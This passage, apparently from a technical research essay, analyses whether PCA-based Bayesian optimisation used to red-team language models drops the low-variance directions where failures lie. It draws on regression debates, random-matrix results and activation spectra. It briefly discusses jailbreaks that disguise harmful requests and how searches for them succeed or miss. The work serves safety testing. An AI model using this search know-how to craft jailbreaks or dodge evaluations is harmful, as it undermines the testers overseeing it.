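That would help classify existing points, but not a search that builds new points in the retained subspace. The mean of the second coordinate is 0.02, so the map back turns 0 on the first axis into (0, 0.02) and can never produce (0, 1). Such a search misses every failure region that the retained subspace doesn't pass through, whether or not the coordinates are independent.

### How often small components matter

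Statisticians have long debated a similar question in regression, where some predict an outcome from the leading components of the inputs instead of the inputs themselves. *Fisher Lecture* (Cook, 2007) recounts the debate. In 1968 Cox objected that there is no logical reason why an outcome should not depend on the least important component. Mosteller and Tukey conceded in 1977 that a malicious person could always invent an outcome that made the leading components useless, but thought that nature was "tricky, but not downright mean".

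Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, replied with four cases in which nature was mean:

| Outcome to predict | Number of inputs | Small component that mattered | Its share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result in chemical engineering | 9 | Eighth | 0.06% |
| Date the monsoon begins | 10 | Tenth | Under 1% |
| An economic outcome | 6 | Fourth and fifth | 0.25% and 0.04% |
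| Height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport | 3 | Third | 0.4% |

In the airport case, the height of the cloud base depends on how humid the air is. The difference between the air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the air would be saturated, is a good measure of humidity. The two temperatures usually rise and fall together, so their sum varies a lot, while their difference, which helps predict the cloud base, varies little. In data from 1966 to 1973, the last principal component was roughly this difference, and it was easily the best predictor of the three.

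Jolliffe suspects that such cases are rather common. Four examples picked to make a point can't show how common they are. Jolliffe also mentions two well-known data sets in which the original analyses found only high-variance components important. But none of the four examples is contrived, so a tester can't dismiss the problem as a mathematical curiosity.

Other evidence, however, suggests that components with larger variances tend to be more closely related to the outcome. In *Comment*, a response to Cook's lecture, Li (2007) simulated random covariance matrices and random linear effects, without tying large effects to large variances. The first component still correlated more strongly with the outcome in 65% of comparisons with another component, and in 73.5% with a second method of drawing the matrices. Artemiou and Li (2009) followed this up with a proof in *On Principal Components and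 Regression*. Díaz-Pachón (2014), in *On the explanatory power of principal components*, summarises the result as showing that the larger-variance component of any pair is more likely to be closer to the outcome. Jones and Artemiou (2018), in *On principal components regression with Hilbertian predictors*, extended the result to infinitely many dimensions and to outcomes that depend non-linearly on one combination of the inputs, as a failure score with a threshold might.

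A formula in *Rejoinder* (2007), Cook's answer to the comments, helps to explain the pattern. Suppose that moving one unit along component j changes the outcome by βⱼ, and that the outcome also contains noise with variance s². The squared correlation between the outcome and component j is then

βⱼ²λⱼ / (s² + β₁²λ₁ + … + β_d²λ_d)

If two components affect the outcome equally per unit, the one with more variance correlates more strongly with it. In the thin cloud, with variances 19 and 1 and no noise, the long axis would account for 95% of the variation in the outcome.

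This is a good reason to use leading components to predict ordinary cases, but a weaker reason to search along them. The long axis correlates more strongly with the score only because ordinary points spread further along it. But a tester can choose how far to move, and a one-unit step changes the score by the same amount along either axis. The results about correlation also describe outcomes that arise in nature independently of the inputs' variances. Red teaming does involve people like Mosteller and Tukey's malicious person, since people who write jailbreaks look for inputs that the developers didn't expect.

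Cook also describes a case in which the directions of highest variance are exactly the ones related to the outcome. Among points with the same outcome, all the inputs vary independently and with equal variance, and a different outcome only shifts their average within some small subspace. These shifts add variance only inside that subspace. The leading components therefore span it and contain all the information the inputs carry about the outcome.

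In Cook's model, a rare failure adds very little variance for PCA to detect. Suppose the variance is 1 in every direction before failing prompts are shifted by 10 units along u. If a fraction p of prompts fail, the variance along u becomes 1 + 100p(1 − p), which is 1.0001 for p = 10⁻⁶. The failure direction is still the first component, as the model implies, but its variance is only 0.01% larger than that of the others.

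Cook's model also treats the inputs as a random sample. Cook considers PCA especially questionable when an experimenter sets the inputs, because their variances then reflect the experimental design. Reference data can be a random sample, but the evaluated points can't, because the search selects them.

### What the surrogate receives

After the cut, the source of new points affects what the surrogate can learn. If the search builds points in a fixed subspace, they all have the same values in the discarded coordinates, so their scores are consistent with each other and the surrogate can fit them well. As trials accumulate, its uncertainty shrinks across the whole retained subspace and the expected improvement approaches zero. To the tester, this looks like a thorough search that found nothing, even if a failure region lies just off the subspace.

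When the search instead runs over a pool of real prompts, the tester sends the model each full prompt, including whatever the discarded coordinates describe, but the surrogate receives only the kept coordinates. If the failure score depends only on the discarded coordinates, and these are independent of the kept ones, the average score is the same everywhere in the kept subspace. The surrogate then has to treat real differences between prompts as noise.

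In the linear model from *Rejoinder*, one can calculate how much noise this adds. After PCA keeps r components, the variance that the surrogate can't explain is

s² + βᵣ₊₁²λᵣ₊₁ + … + β_d²λ_d

Suppose the failure score is 0.02z₁ + 0.5z₂, where z₁ has variance 99 and z₂ has variance 1, and the score itself has no noise. PCA keeps z₁, which has 99% of the variance in the data, and drops z₂. But z₂ accounts for 86% of the variance in the score, and all of that now looks like noise.

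The variance spectrum doesn't show when this has happened. Van der Veen (2023), in *A note on the variance in principal component regression*, points out that the eigenvalues can't show how badly a regression fits when it leaves out important dimensions. The note also shows that the remaining estimates can then be less precise than those from a regression on all the inputs, although they are usually more precise.

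A Gaussian process has two ways to account for score differences that the kept coordinates don't explain. It can use a large noise term, which makes its prediction nearly flat. All untried prompts then have about the same expected improvement, so choosing among them is no better than drawing at random. It can also use a very short length scale, which puts a narrow peak at every high-scoring prompt. The search then queries prompts whose kept coordinates are close to those of the high-scoring ones, even though these prompts fail no more often than others.

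If the tested model always gives the same response to the same prompt, and the classifier always gives that response the same score, the scores contain no real noise. A surrogate that still needs a large noise term either has lost coordinates that affect the score or uses a kernel that doesn't suit it.

### Fewer points than dimensions

The variances so far have been those of the whole distribution. In practice, PCA estimates them from a sample, which may contain fewer points than there are dimensions. After PCA subtracts the mean, 100 points span at most 99 directions. The smaller Llama 2 model has 4,096 activations per token, so with 100 points at least 3,997 directions have zero sample variance. The variance cut removes these directions at any threshold, even 100%. A program may still list components for them, but as Shlens explains, these are just extra perpendicular vectors that fill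 up the matrix.

Every point in the retained subspace is the sample mean plus some combination of the differences between sampled points. If all the sampled prompts have the same value on some axis, every new point will have that value too.

A random direction has on average 99/4,096, or 2.4%, of its squared length inside the span of the sample, so *a* is about 0.16. If the model fails everywhere beyond 10 units along that direction, the search has to move about 64 units to reach a failure. If the model fails only inside a ball of radius 2 centred 10 units along that direction, the search can't reach the ball, because it can't get within 9.8 units of the centre.

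Regression has the same problem. *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression* (2024) shows that if the sample size is smaller than the rank of the true covariance matrix, the sample's span will almost certainly not contain the direction of the true effect. The paper calls the resulting bias unavoidable. Spanning 4,096 dimensions takes at least 4,097 points, and keeping more components can't make up for missing data.

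A small sample matters less if the failure score depends on the few directions in which the data vary most, since 100 points may be enough to find those. But the sampled points hardly differ along a failure direction with low variance, so the sample probably captures even less of it than of a random direction.

### Variances that differ by chance

Having more points than dimensions isn't enough to make the estimates reliable. Suppose the data have 40 dimensions and the true variance is 1 in all of them. As *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (2010) describes, the sample variances all approach 1 if the number of points grows while the number of dimensions stays the same. But if both are large and their ratio d/n is fixed, the sample variances spread over the interval

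(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

This is the range of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. For 100 points in 40 dimensions, it runs from about 0.14 to 2.7, so the largest sample variance is about twenty times the smallest, although every direction has the same true variance. With 4,000 points, the range is still 0.81 to 1.21.

These chance differences affect which directions the variance threshold removes. A 95% threshold would drop two of the 40 directions if it used the true variances, but it drops about seven when it uses the sample variances from 100 points, because the smallest ones add up to so little. Since chance determines which seven are dropped, a given failure direction loses 17.5% of its squared length on average. With that loss, the formula above implies that the search would pass about 4.2 units from the centre of a failure region 10 units away, and would miss the region if its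 radius is 2.

PCA can also miss a direction that really does vary more than the others. According to *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026), for n points in d dimensions, the direction's variance must be more than 1 + √(d/n) times that of the others to stand out. For 100 points in 40 dimensions, the factor is 1.63. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered this threshold for complex-valued data, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*.

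*Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) gives formulas for what PCA finds on either side of the threshold. If the direction has variance 1 + β and all the others have variance 1, the largest sample variance above the threshold is (1 + β)(1 + d/(nβ)). The squared cosine of the angle between the first sample component and the true direction is

(1 − d/(nβ²)) / (1 + d/(nβ))

Below the threshold it is zero. For 100 points in 40 dimensions, this gives:

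| True variance of the direction (all others 1) | Largest sample variance | Angle between the first sample component and the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 90° |
| 2 | 2.8 | 49° |
| 3 | 3.6 | 30° |
| 5 | 5.5 | 20° |

The first component does not pick up a direction whose variance is 50% above the rest. When the direction has twice the variance of the rest, the first component is still slightly more than 45 degrees away from it. The formulas are exact only in the limit of many points and dimensions, so with 40 dimensions the change at the threshold is more gradual. They also assume independent draws, which fits reference data better than evaluated points, because a search chooses each point based on the earlier ones.

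By the same threshold, PCA would need more than d/β² prompts to detect the rare failure in Cook's model, where the variance along the failure direction was 1.0001. With β = 0.0001 and the 768 dimensions of the sentence embeddings that Lee and colleagues used, that is about 77 billion prompts, of which around 77,000 would already be failures.

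## Whether weighting and refitting bring a lost direction back

Two features of PCA-BO could bring back a lost failure direction. It gives points with better scores more weight when PCA chooses the subspace, and it repeats that choice after every trial, so a direction dropped in one round can return in the next. Suppose 90 points fill the box, and one of them lies near a failure region and has the highest failure score so far. Its squared weight is about 13% of the total, against 1.1% if all points counted equally, so it pulls the components towards itself. If later trials score higher, they take the top ranks and the weights of the worse points shrink, which Raponi and colleagues call a "self-adjusting discount factor". They also considered calculating the weights directly from the scores, but this would add parameters to tune, and the weights would no longer change when the search found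 better points.

Neither Raponi and colleagues nor Antonov and colleagues report which directions their searches dropped or whether any came back. But the weights depend only on the ranks, so we can calculate their effect for simple failure scores.

### A steadily rising score

Suppose the evaluated points fill a box evenly, with every coordinate between −1 and 1, and the failure score rises steadily with the first coordinate, x₁, and depends on nothing else. Let u be a point's rank divided by the number of points, so that u is close to 0 for the best point and 1 for the worst. With many points, x₁ = 1 − 2u and the raw weight is −ln u. PCA-BO multiplies each point by its weight before computing variances. Up to a constant factor, the variance along x₁ is then

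E[(ln u)²(1 − 2u)²] − (E[(−ln u)(1 − 2u)])² = 35/27 − 1/4 ≈ 1.05

Along any other coordinate, a point's position has nothing to do with its rank, and the variance is

E[(ln u)²] × 1/3 = 2/3

The failure direction therefore has about 1.57 times the variance of the others, and PCA ranks it first. Numerical integration gives a ratio of about 2.5 if the score rises with the sum of many coordinates, because positions along the failure direction are then roughly normally distributed.

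These ratios hold for infinitely many points. By the detection threshold for sample components, the first component in 40 dimensions would begin to turn towards a direction with a ratio of 1.57 only after roughly 650 points, and PCA-BO's whole budget there is 450. For a ratio of 2.5, about 70 points would be enough. PCA can keep a direction without ranking it first, so a graded score improves the odds of keeping it even with fewer points.

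The result also depends on how PCA-BO applies its weights. In *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, a tutorial on the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES, Hansen (2016) compares two ways of measuring how the best points vary on a steady slope, using an example where 50 of 150 points are selected. The variance in the direction of the slope grows when distances are measured from the mean of the distribution that produced all 150 points, but always shrinks when they are measured from the mean of the 50 selected points, because those points all lie at the same end. Hansen warns that a search using the second method tends to converge too early.

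PCA-BO also subtracts the mean of its weighted points, but it avoids the shrinkage because multiplying a good point by a large weight moves it further from the centre. Using the same weights in the ordinary way, to average squared distances from the weighted mean, would make the variance along the slope 0.58 times that of the other directions.

For functions with weak global structure, Raponi and colleagues suggest dropping the weights and fitting PCA only to a fixed percentage of the best points. This would do harm on a steady slope, because the best fifth of the points all lie in the last fifth of the box, so their variance along the slope is 1/25 of their variance in any other direction.

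### High scores along a ridge

Now suppose the failure score is highest at x₁ = 0 and falls off equally on both sides. The high scores then form a ridge through the middle of the box. The best points are those closest to the crest, so the distance |x₁| equals u, and the weighted variance along x₁ is

E[(ln u)²u²] = 2/27

The variance along x₁ is one ninth of the variance along any other coordinate, so PCA ranks x₁ last even though it is the only coordinate that affects the score. Here the score doesn't change at all along the leading components, which Raponi and colleagues expected to mark rapid change.

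If one direction has v times the variance of each of the others, with v below 1, PCA with a 95% variance threshold drops it whenever there are at least 1 + 19v dimensions. For v = 1/9, four dimensions are enough. The calculation can be repeated for a crest away from the centre. The following values assume infinitely many points.

| Position of the crest | Weighted variance across the ridge (other directions 1) | Fewest dimensions in which a 95% threshold drops this direction |
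|---|---|---|
| Centre of the box | 0.11 | 4 |
| A quarter of the way to the edge | 0.22 | 6 |
| Halfway to the edge | 0.60 | 13 |
| Three quarters of the way | 1.16 | Keeps it |
| At the edge (a steady slope) | 1.57 | Keeps it |

Dropping the direction does no harm in the first row, because PCA-BO then holds x₁ at its mean, which lies exactly on the crest. The search also benefits from having one fewer dimension to explore.

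In the second and third rows, dropping the direction can make the search miss every failure. If the crest is at x₁ = 0.5 and the model fails only within 0.1 of it, a search that stays at x₁ = 0 will never find one. A wider failure region might reach the centre. The ratio passes 1 when the crest is about two thirds of the way to the edge, and beyond that point PCA tends to keep the direction.

A language model could produce a score of this kind when a jailbreak disguises a harmful request. With too little disguise, the model detects the request and refuses, and with too much, it can no longer interpret the request. The failures lie at some intermediate amount of disguise, and there is no reason to expect that amount to be the average of the prompts tried so far.

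### The comparison with CMA-ES

Raponi and colleagues note that their weights resemble those of CMA-ES, although the methods have different motivations. In each round, CMA-ES draws points from a normal distribution, moves the mean towards the best of them, and adjusts the covariance matrix to make successful steps more likely. Hansen describes the aim as matching the contour lines of the function. On a quadratic function, this means that the covariance matrix approximates the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the function curves in each direction. Because the covariance matrix approximates the inverse, the distribution is narrowest in the direction where the function curves most.

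The best points have this shape even without adaptation. Shir and Yehudayoff (2018), in *On the Covariance-Hessian Relation in Evolution Strategies*, study a procedure that draws λ points from a normal distribution with equal variance in all directions, keeps the best one, and repeats this many times. They prove that on a quadratic function, the covariance matrix of the kept points approaches a multiple of the inverse Hessian as λ grows. If the function curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, the kept points have a hundredth of the variance in the sharper direction. The result holds wherever the distribution is centred.

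The proof assumes that the centre never moves, and Shir and Yehudayoff say the required values of λ seem impractically large. *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020) proves convergence to a multiple of the inverse Hessian for a related algorithm that adapts its distribution during the search.

The ridge is a typical case because, near any smooth peak, good points vary least in the direction that affects the score most. This suits CMA-ES, which takes short steps across the ridge and long ones along it. PCA-BO gets similar information from its good points, but once it drops the direction across the ridge, it takes no steps that way.

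*LABCAT* (Visser, van Daalen and Schoeman, 2023) also uses score-weighted principal components without dropping any. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation that searches a small box around the best point so far. In each round it rotates the box to line up with the components and sets the length of each side separately. The paper illustrates this on the Rosenbrock function, whose low values lie in a narrow, curved valley. LABCAT minimises, so this valley corresponds to a ridge in a search for high failure scores. Progress was slow without the rotation because the box had to shrink to fit the valley, whereas the rotated box had its long side along the valley and the search reached the optimum with less effort. In LABCAT, a component with high variance marks a direction that is safe for long steps, which is nearly the opposite of how Raponi and colleagues interpret it.

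PCA-BO also has too little data for a reliable covariance estimate. Hansen reports that when a function curves equally in all directions, so that the true variances are equal, it takes about 10 equally weighted points per dimension to keep the largest estimated variance below ten times the smallest. That is 400 points in 40 dimensions. PCA-BO weights its points unequally, so its 90 starting points in 40 dimensions are equivalent to only about 20 equally weighted ones, and all 450 points at the end of the run are equivalent to about 87. CMA-ES usually can't evaluate enough points to select 400 per round either, so it combines estimates from many rounds. This works because it keeps sampling in every direction.

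In experiments by Antonov and colleagues, PCA-BO and its kernel version performed about as well as or better than CMA-ES in 20 dimensions, except on F21 and F22, the two functions with many separately oriented basins. In higher dimensions, CMA-ES did better overall. By the time the other methods finished evaluating their starting sets, CMA-ES had already found much better points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping directions, since CMA-ES differs from PCA-BO in many other ways.

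Keeping every direction doesn't guarantee that a search will find a rare failure either. *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (Gissler, 2026) notes that earlier convergence proofs for evolution strategies covered only functions with a single optimum. Its new proof allows any number of local minima, but applies to a simpler algorithm than CMA-ES, which adapts its step size but not its covariance matrix. If this simpler algorithm starts close enough to a local minimum with small enough steps, it converges there with high probability, even if a better minimum exists elsewhere. A search for failures could likewise settle on a harmless response with a fairly high score. Because the algorithm samples from a normal distribution, it has at least a small chance of sampling any region, whereas PCA-BO has no chance of sampling a region that its current subspace misses.

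### Scores that only record pass or fail

The slope and the ridge both have graded scores, like the classifier scores Lee and colleagues used, which can rise before the model fails. Other tests only record whether something happened, such as whether an AI agent deleted a file it was told to keep. Until the search finds a failure, all the points have the same score, so their ranks contain no information about where failures lie.

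Raponi and colleagues give no rule for tied scores. If a program orders tied points arbitrarily, some get much larger weights than others for no reason. With 100 points, the covariance estimate is then only about as reliable as one from 22 equally weighted points. Giving all tied points the same rank would avoid this, and PCA would then work as if there were no weights.

The weights begin to help once a point fails. If one of 100 points fails and the other 99 keep an arbitrary order, the failing point has 12% of the total squared weight instead of 1%. Whether this is enough depends on how much the points already vary along the failure direction. Points that fill a box evenly vary as much along that direction as along any other. But if a tester starts from ordinary prompts or activations, the points may vary very little along it.

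Let the standard deviation be 1 in every ordinary direction and 0.1 along the failure direction, and let the failing point lie at 0.3 on that direction, three of its own standard deviations from the mean. The squared distance of the failing point is 0.09, so the weighted variance becomes about

0.12 × 0.09 + 0.88 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02

The variance along the failure direction has doubled, from 0.01 to about 0.02, but it is still a fiftieth of the variance along an ordinary direction. In 40 dimensions, a 95% threshold would still drop the failure direction. For its variance to match the others, the failing point would have to lie about 29 standard deviations out along that direction.

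The rule for ties changes these numbers considerably:

| Ranks of the 99 passing points | Share of squared weight held by the failing point | Variance along the failure direction (ordinary directions 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All second | 1.4% | 0.011 |
| 2 to 100, in arbitrary order | 12% | 0.02 |
| All 51, the average of ranks 2 to 100 | 32% | 0.035 |
| All last | 100% | 0.09 |

In the last row, the passing points have zero weight, so PCA keeps a single component, the line from the mean through the failing point. The search could return to that failure, but only along this line. Under the other rules, finding more failures wouldn't help much if they also lay three standard deviations out, because the variance along the failure direction could not exceed 0.09 however much weight they had.

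PCA can drop the failure direction while keeping nearly everything else about the failing point. In 40 dimensions, that point is typically about 6.2 units from the mean across the 39 ordinary directions, but only 0.3 along the failure direction. A subspace that keeps the 6.2 units but loses the 0.3 preserves 99.8% of the squared distance from the mean. The search can then get close to the failing point, but it stays near 0 on the coordinate that made the model fail.

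Weights based on the scores can do even worse here. Visser and colleagues scale the scores so that the best point has weight 1 and the worst has weight 0, and they measure all positions from the best point. With one failure and a pass/fail score, the failing point is the best point, so it is at distance 0, and every passing point has weight 0. All the weighted data are then zero, so PCA can't identify any direction. LABCAT can still continue because it doesn't drop any directions, but it gets no useful rotation.

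### The feedback between subspace and search

New points make it harder for a discarded direction to return. They all lie almost exactly at the mean along that direction, so adding them reduces the variance along it.

If PCA discards a direction in every round of a 40-dimensional run, only the 90 starting points, out of 450 in total, vary along it. By the end, the unweighted variance along that direction has fallen to a fifth of its starting value, so the next refit is more likely to discard it again.

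This also lets PCA discard more directions. Suppose all 40 directions start with equal variance and all points count equally. A 95% threshold drops two directions in the first round. If new points spread over the kept directions as widely as the starting points did, the variance along the two dropped directions keeps falling, and together they soon account for much less than the 5% of total variance that PCA may discard. PCA can then drop a third direction once there are 190 points and a fourth at 414. This calculation ignores sampling noise, which would make PCA drop many more directions from the start.

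Rank weights can make the feedback weaker or much stronger. If all 360 later points score lower than the starting points, the starting set keeps 77% of the squared weight, and the variance along the discarded direction falls only slightly. If they all score higher, the starting set keeps only 0.16%, so a search that finds high scores inside its subspace loses almost all its information about the directions outside it. Finding many mild failures of one kind might therefore make a tester less likely to find a severe failure of another kind.

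Arabas, Stelmaszczyk and colleagues (2025) observed a similar collapse in a search that has no variance threshold (*Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy without a matrix*). Their version of CMA-ES stores successful steps from recent rounds and creates new points as random combinations of them. It also adds random movement in every direction, which fades as the search goes on. They tested it on a quadratic function in 30 dimensions, with 120 points per round and a fixed step size.

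When the method kept the last 60 rounds, it behaved much like ordinary CMA-ES. When it kept only 10, it improved faster at first and then stalled. The variances of the new points indicated that they were confined to a low-dimensional subspace, which Arabas and colleagues call a fundamental obstacle to reaching the optimum. Ten rounds contain 1,200 points, easily enough to cover 30 dimensions, but the points had become too similar to each other. PCA-BO keeps all its points, so it wouldn't stall for exactly this reason. However, its weights can reduce the influence of the starting set so much that the effect is nearly the same as discarding it.

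Antonov and colleagues note that PCA-BO also differs from evolutionary algorithms in how its points are distributed. An evolutionary algorithm that draws its population from a single normal distribution produces one cloud of points, which PCA describes well. Expected improvement is more likely to produce several clusters and isolated points, and PCA then mostly describes how far apart the clusters are. If all the clusters lie in the same retained subspace, the distances between them contain no information about the discarded directions.

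### What can break the loop

A discarded direction can return if the ranks change in its favour. If the retained subspace contains only low scores, the best starting points keep their high ranks and continue to pull the components towards them. This helps only if the score is graded, because otherwise a starting point near a failure region scores no better than the rest. The pull of a single point also weakens as the search adds points. The best point's share of the squared weight falls from 13% among 90 points to 4% among 450.

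The subspace can also rotate. PCA-BO dropped about 40% of the dimensions on average, and in a small sample the dropped components are partly the result of chance. If each round dropped a fresh random 40%, a given failure direction would on average keep 60% of its squared length. New points would then have 60% of the ordinary variance along it, and its variance at the end would be

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

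instead of 0.2. In practice the choices are far from independent, since each refit uses all the earlier points and only one new one. A new point that takes first place can turn the subspace noticeably, but one with a poor score hardly changes it.

Fitting PCA to a random subset of the evaluated points, as Antonov and colleagues suggest for the kernel version, would make the components vary more from round to round, so a lost direction might return by chance. But a random subset has, on average, the same low variance along the discarded direction as the full set, and subsampling can't add the variation that the later points lack.

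Fresh random points can restore a lost direction because they vary in every direction, but PCA-BO takes random points only at the start. If a tester chose 36 of the 360 later points at random from the full box, the final variance along a direction that PCA always discards would be 0.28 instead of 0.2. This small gain would use 8% of the budget and might not bring the direction back. The random points would be more useful if one landed near a failure region and a graded score gave it a top rank. In a high-dimensional space, though, this may be about as unlikely as finding the failure by random search.

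Raponi and colleagues propose fitting PCA locally for functions with many separate basins. This would prevent one group of good points from hiding another. Each cluster would get its own components, and the search would hold discarded coordinates at that cluster's mean instead of the mean of all the points. A ridge away from the centre of the box would then no longer be a problem if a cluster had formed on it.

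But local PCA has fewer points for each fit. If 90 points form three equal clusters in 40 dimensions, each cluster spans at most 29 directions, so PCA loses at least 11 before it applies any threshold. LABCAT avoids this loss by keeping all the directions. Because its box surrounds the best point found so far, LABCAT can follow any direction from there, but it will only find a failure it can reach by moving from one better point to the next.

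## Where failures lie in language-model embeddings and activations

Tembine's theorem proves that discarding low-variance directions can remove all the information the data contain about a failure, but it doesn't show whether failure directions in real language models have low variance. Nobody has tested this directly in a search for failures. The available evidence comes from research on what the principal components of activations contain and how changing those components affects a model's output.

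### Variance spectra of real models

Most of the variance in a model's activations can lie in very few dimensions. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model with 12 layers, or blocks, two of the 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after block 3.

In other measurements, the variance looks much more evenly spread across components. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) needed 119 components to reach 95% of the variance in Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, over 150 prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. But 150 prompts yield at most 149 components, and even if all 149 had equal variance, 142 would be enough to reach 95%. The figure of 119 therefore reflects the sample size at least as much as the model.

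Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that most of the concentration of variance in GPT-2 comes from *massive activations*. Language models produce these extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. Variance depends on squared distance from the mean, so these few tokens can outweigh all the rest. If one token in 100 lies 50 times as far from the mean as the others typically do, it accounts for about 96% of the total variance.

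Delisle and Tan ran PCA on the middle layers of several models reading Wikipedia text, first with all tokens and then without the first token of each passage:

| Model | First component's share of variance, all tokens | Share without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

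With all tokens included, a 95% variance threshold would keep only one component in each of the first four models. A search in that subspace could change only the size of the massive activation. Without the first token in GPT-2, no component explains more than 3.9% of the variance, so the same threshold keeps at least 25 components.

Dropping the first token isn't enough for every model, as the Qwen and Pythia rows show. Filtering activations by length can work better. When Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of Qwen3-8B activations that were more than five times the median length, the first component's share of the variance at one layer fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. Without such a filter, PCA may produce a subspace that describes less than 1% of the tokens.

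The spectrum also changes with depth. In the small model Pythia-160M, the first component accounts for 5% of the variance in the token embeddings, about 93% in the middle layers, and 6% after the final normalisation, a rescaling step before the output. In untrained copies of the model, its share stays at around 4 to 5% throughout, so training creates the concentration. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that later layers need fewer components than early ones to reach the same share of variance, which matches the rise but not the later fall. A variance threshold that keeps hundreds of components at one layer may therefore keep only one or two at another.

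These measurements don't apply directly to the sentence embeddings that Lee and colleagues search. Their encoder averages over the tokens of a sentence and scales each average to length one, so no single text can dominate the variance by being very long or containing an extreme token. PCA on these embeddings may still drop a failure direction, but probably not because of massive activations.

### What happens when the low-variance part is missing

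Salfati, of the company fraQtl AI, projected GPT-2's activations at blocks 3 to 8 onto their leading components and measured the model's *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
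| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Even the last 0.1% of the variance makes a large difference. Without it, perplexity is three times as high.

This affects a search that builds complete activations inside the retained subspace. With a 95% threshold, the search would be testing a model that can hardly predict text any more, and any failures it found might be nonsense. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a safety audit of models that process images and text, counts only responses that pass a coherence check, because a safety judge may otherwise score gibberish as unsafe. A tester can reduce the problem by starting from a real prompt's activations and adding only the change the search proposes. The discarded coordinates then keep the prompt's values, although the search still can't move along them.

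Massive activations probably explain much of Salfati's result. If the leading components mainly describe a few extreme tokens, keeping 95% of the variance preserves little of what the model computed about the rest of the text.

Salfati's explanation is that a direction's importance equals its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. Salfati measured sensitivity by adding noise along each component in turn, scaled to 1% of the activation's length, and recording how much the next-token prediction changed. The effect, averaged over tokens, was about the same along all 768 components. Salfati concludes that importance is spread broadly and that no direction is safe to discard. But if sensitivity is equal along every component, the formula makes importance exactly as concentrated as variance, so the formula can't explain the table.

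The equal sensitivity still helps in planning a search, because a step of a given size changes the output about as much along a low-variance component as along a high-variance one. However, the noise was small, and the test measured average changes in prediction, which may differ from the changes that lead to a failure.

### Evidence from a second group

Salfati's study is small, with a single author from a company and 16 text samples for evaluation. Delisle and Tan, at the University of Chicago, provide independent evidence that variance is a poor guide to what an activation contains. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the sentiment, topic or emotion of a text from activations. In GPT-2, accuracy was 80.02% with the full activations and 80.04% after they removed the first component, which holds most of the variance. With only that component, it was 38%. In all eight models they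 tested, removing the first component changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The first component does affect the output, though. Delisle and Tan also replaced its value with an average while the model was reading, either one average for all tokens or a separate average for each position in the text. Converted from their figures into perplexity, the results were:

| Model | Unchanged | Same average everywhere | Average for each position | Random direction removed |
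|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 51 | 113 | 51 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 100 | 13 | 13 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 23 | 40 | 27 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13 | 4,600 | 85 | 13 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the component with nearly all the variance must have the right value at each position for the model to work properly, but that value hardly depends on the text. In Pythia and especially Qwen, replacing the component with its average for each position still does damage, so its value must differ between texts in a way that the model uses. A high-variance component can therefore have a large effect on the output even when it contains little information about the topic or sentiment.

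A high share of explained variance can hide the same problem in other methods. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a small number of learned directions. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rebuilt activations captured 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. If the failure score depends on the variance outside the first component, a tester who relies on the 99.96% figure would greatly overestimate how much relevant information the rebuilt activations keep.

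### Predictive directions in Mistral 7B

Salfati also compared PCA with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for the directions in one data set that best predict another. Salfati used both methods to predict the output of the last block (block 31) from that of block 15 in Mistral 7B, an open model with 4,096 numbers per token. The top 128 PCA directions and the top 128 CCA directions overlapped by only 4%. The CCA directions explained 23% more of the final block's variation than the same number of PCA directions at every size tested.

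By the usual measure, two random 128-dimensional subspaces would overlap by about 3% (128/4,096). An overlap of 4% therefore means that PCA finds the predictive directions little better than chance. It doesn't mean that these directions tend to have low variance, since the overlap would then be below 3%.

Two features of the method also make the comparison less reliable. Salfati fitted CCA on 8,192 tokens, only twice the number of dimensions, so many of the CCA directions may come from noise, which would push the overlap towards the chance level. CCA also rescales all directions to equal variance before comparing them, so it is likely to pick directions that PCA ranks low.

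### PCA in tests of detection and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a method can find a direction for a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The benchmark has 500 concepts, each with 144 training texts, half of which contain the concept. The tests use two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

The first task, detection, is to identify which new texts contain the concept. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. PCA scored 0.652, and the direction from the average activation of texts without the concept to the average of texts with it scored 0.942.

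The second task is steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations to make the model write about the concept. Another language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the overall score combines the three ratings. PCA scored 0.105 and the difference in averages scored 0.239. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

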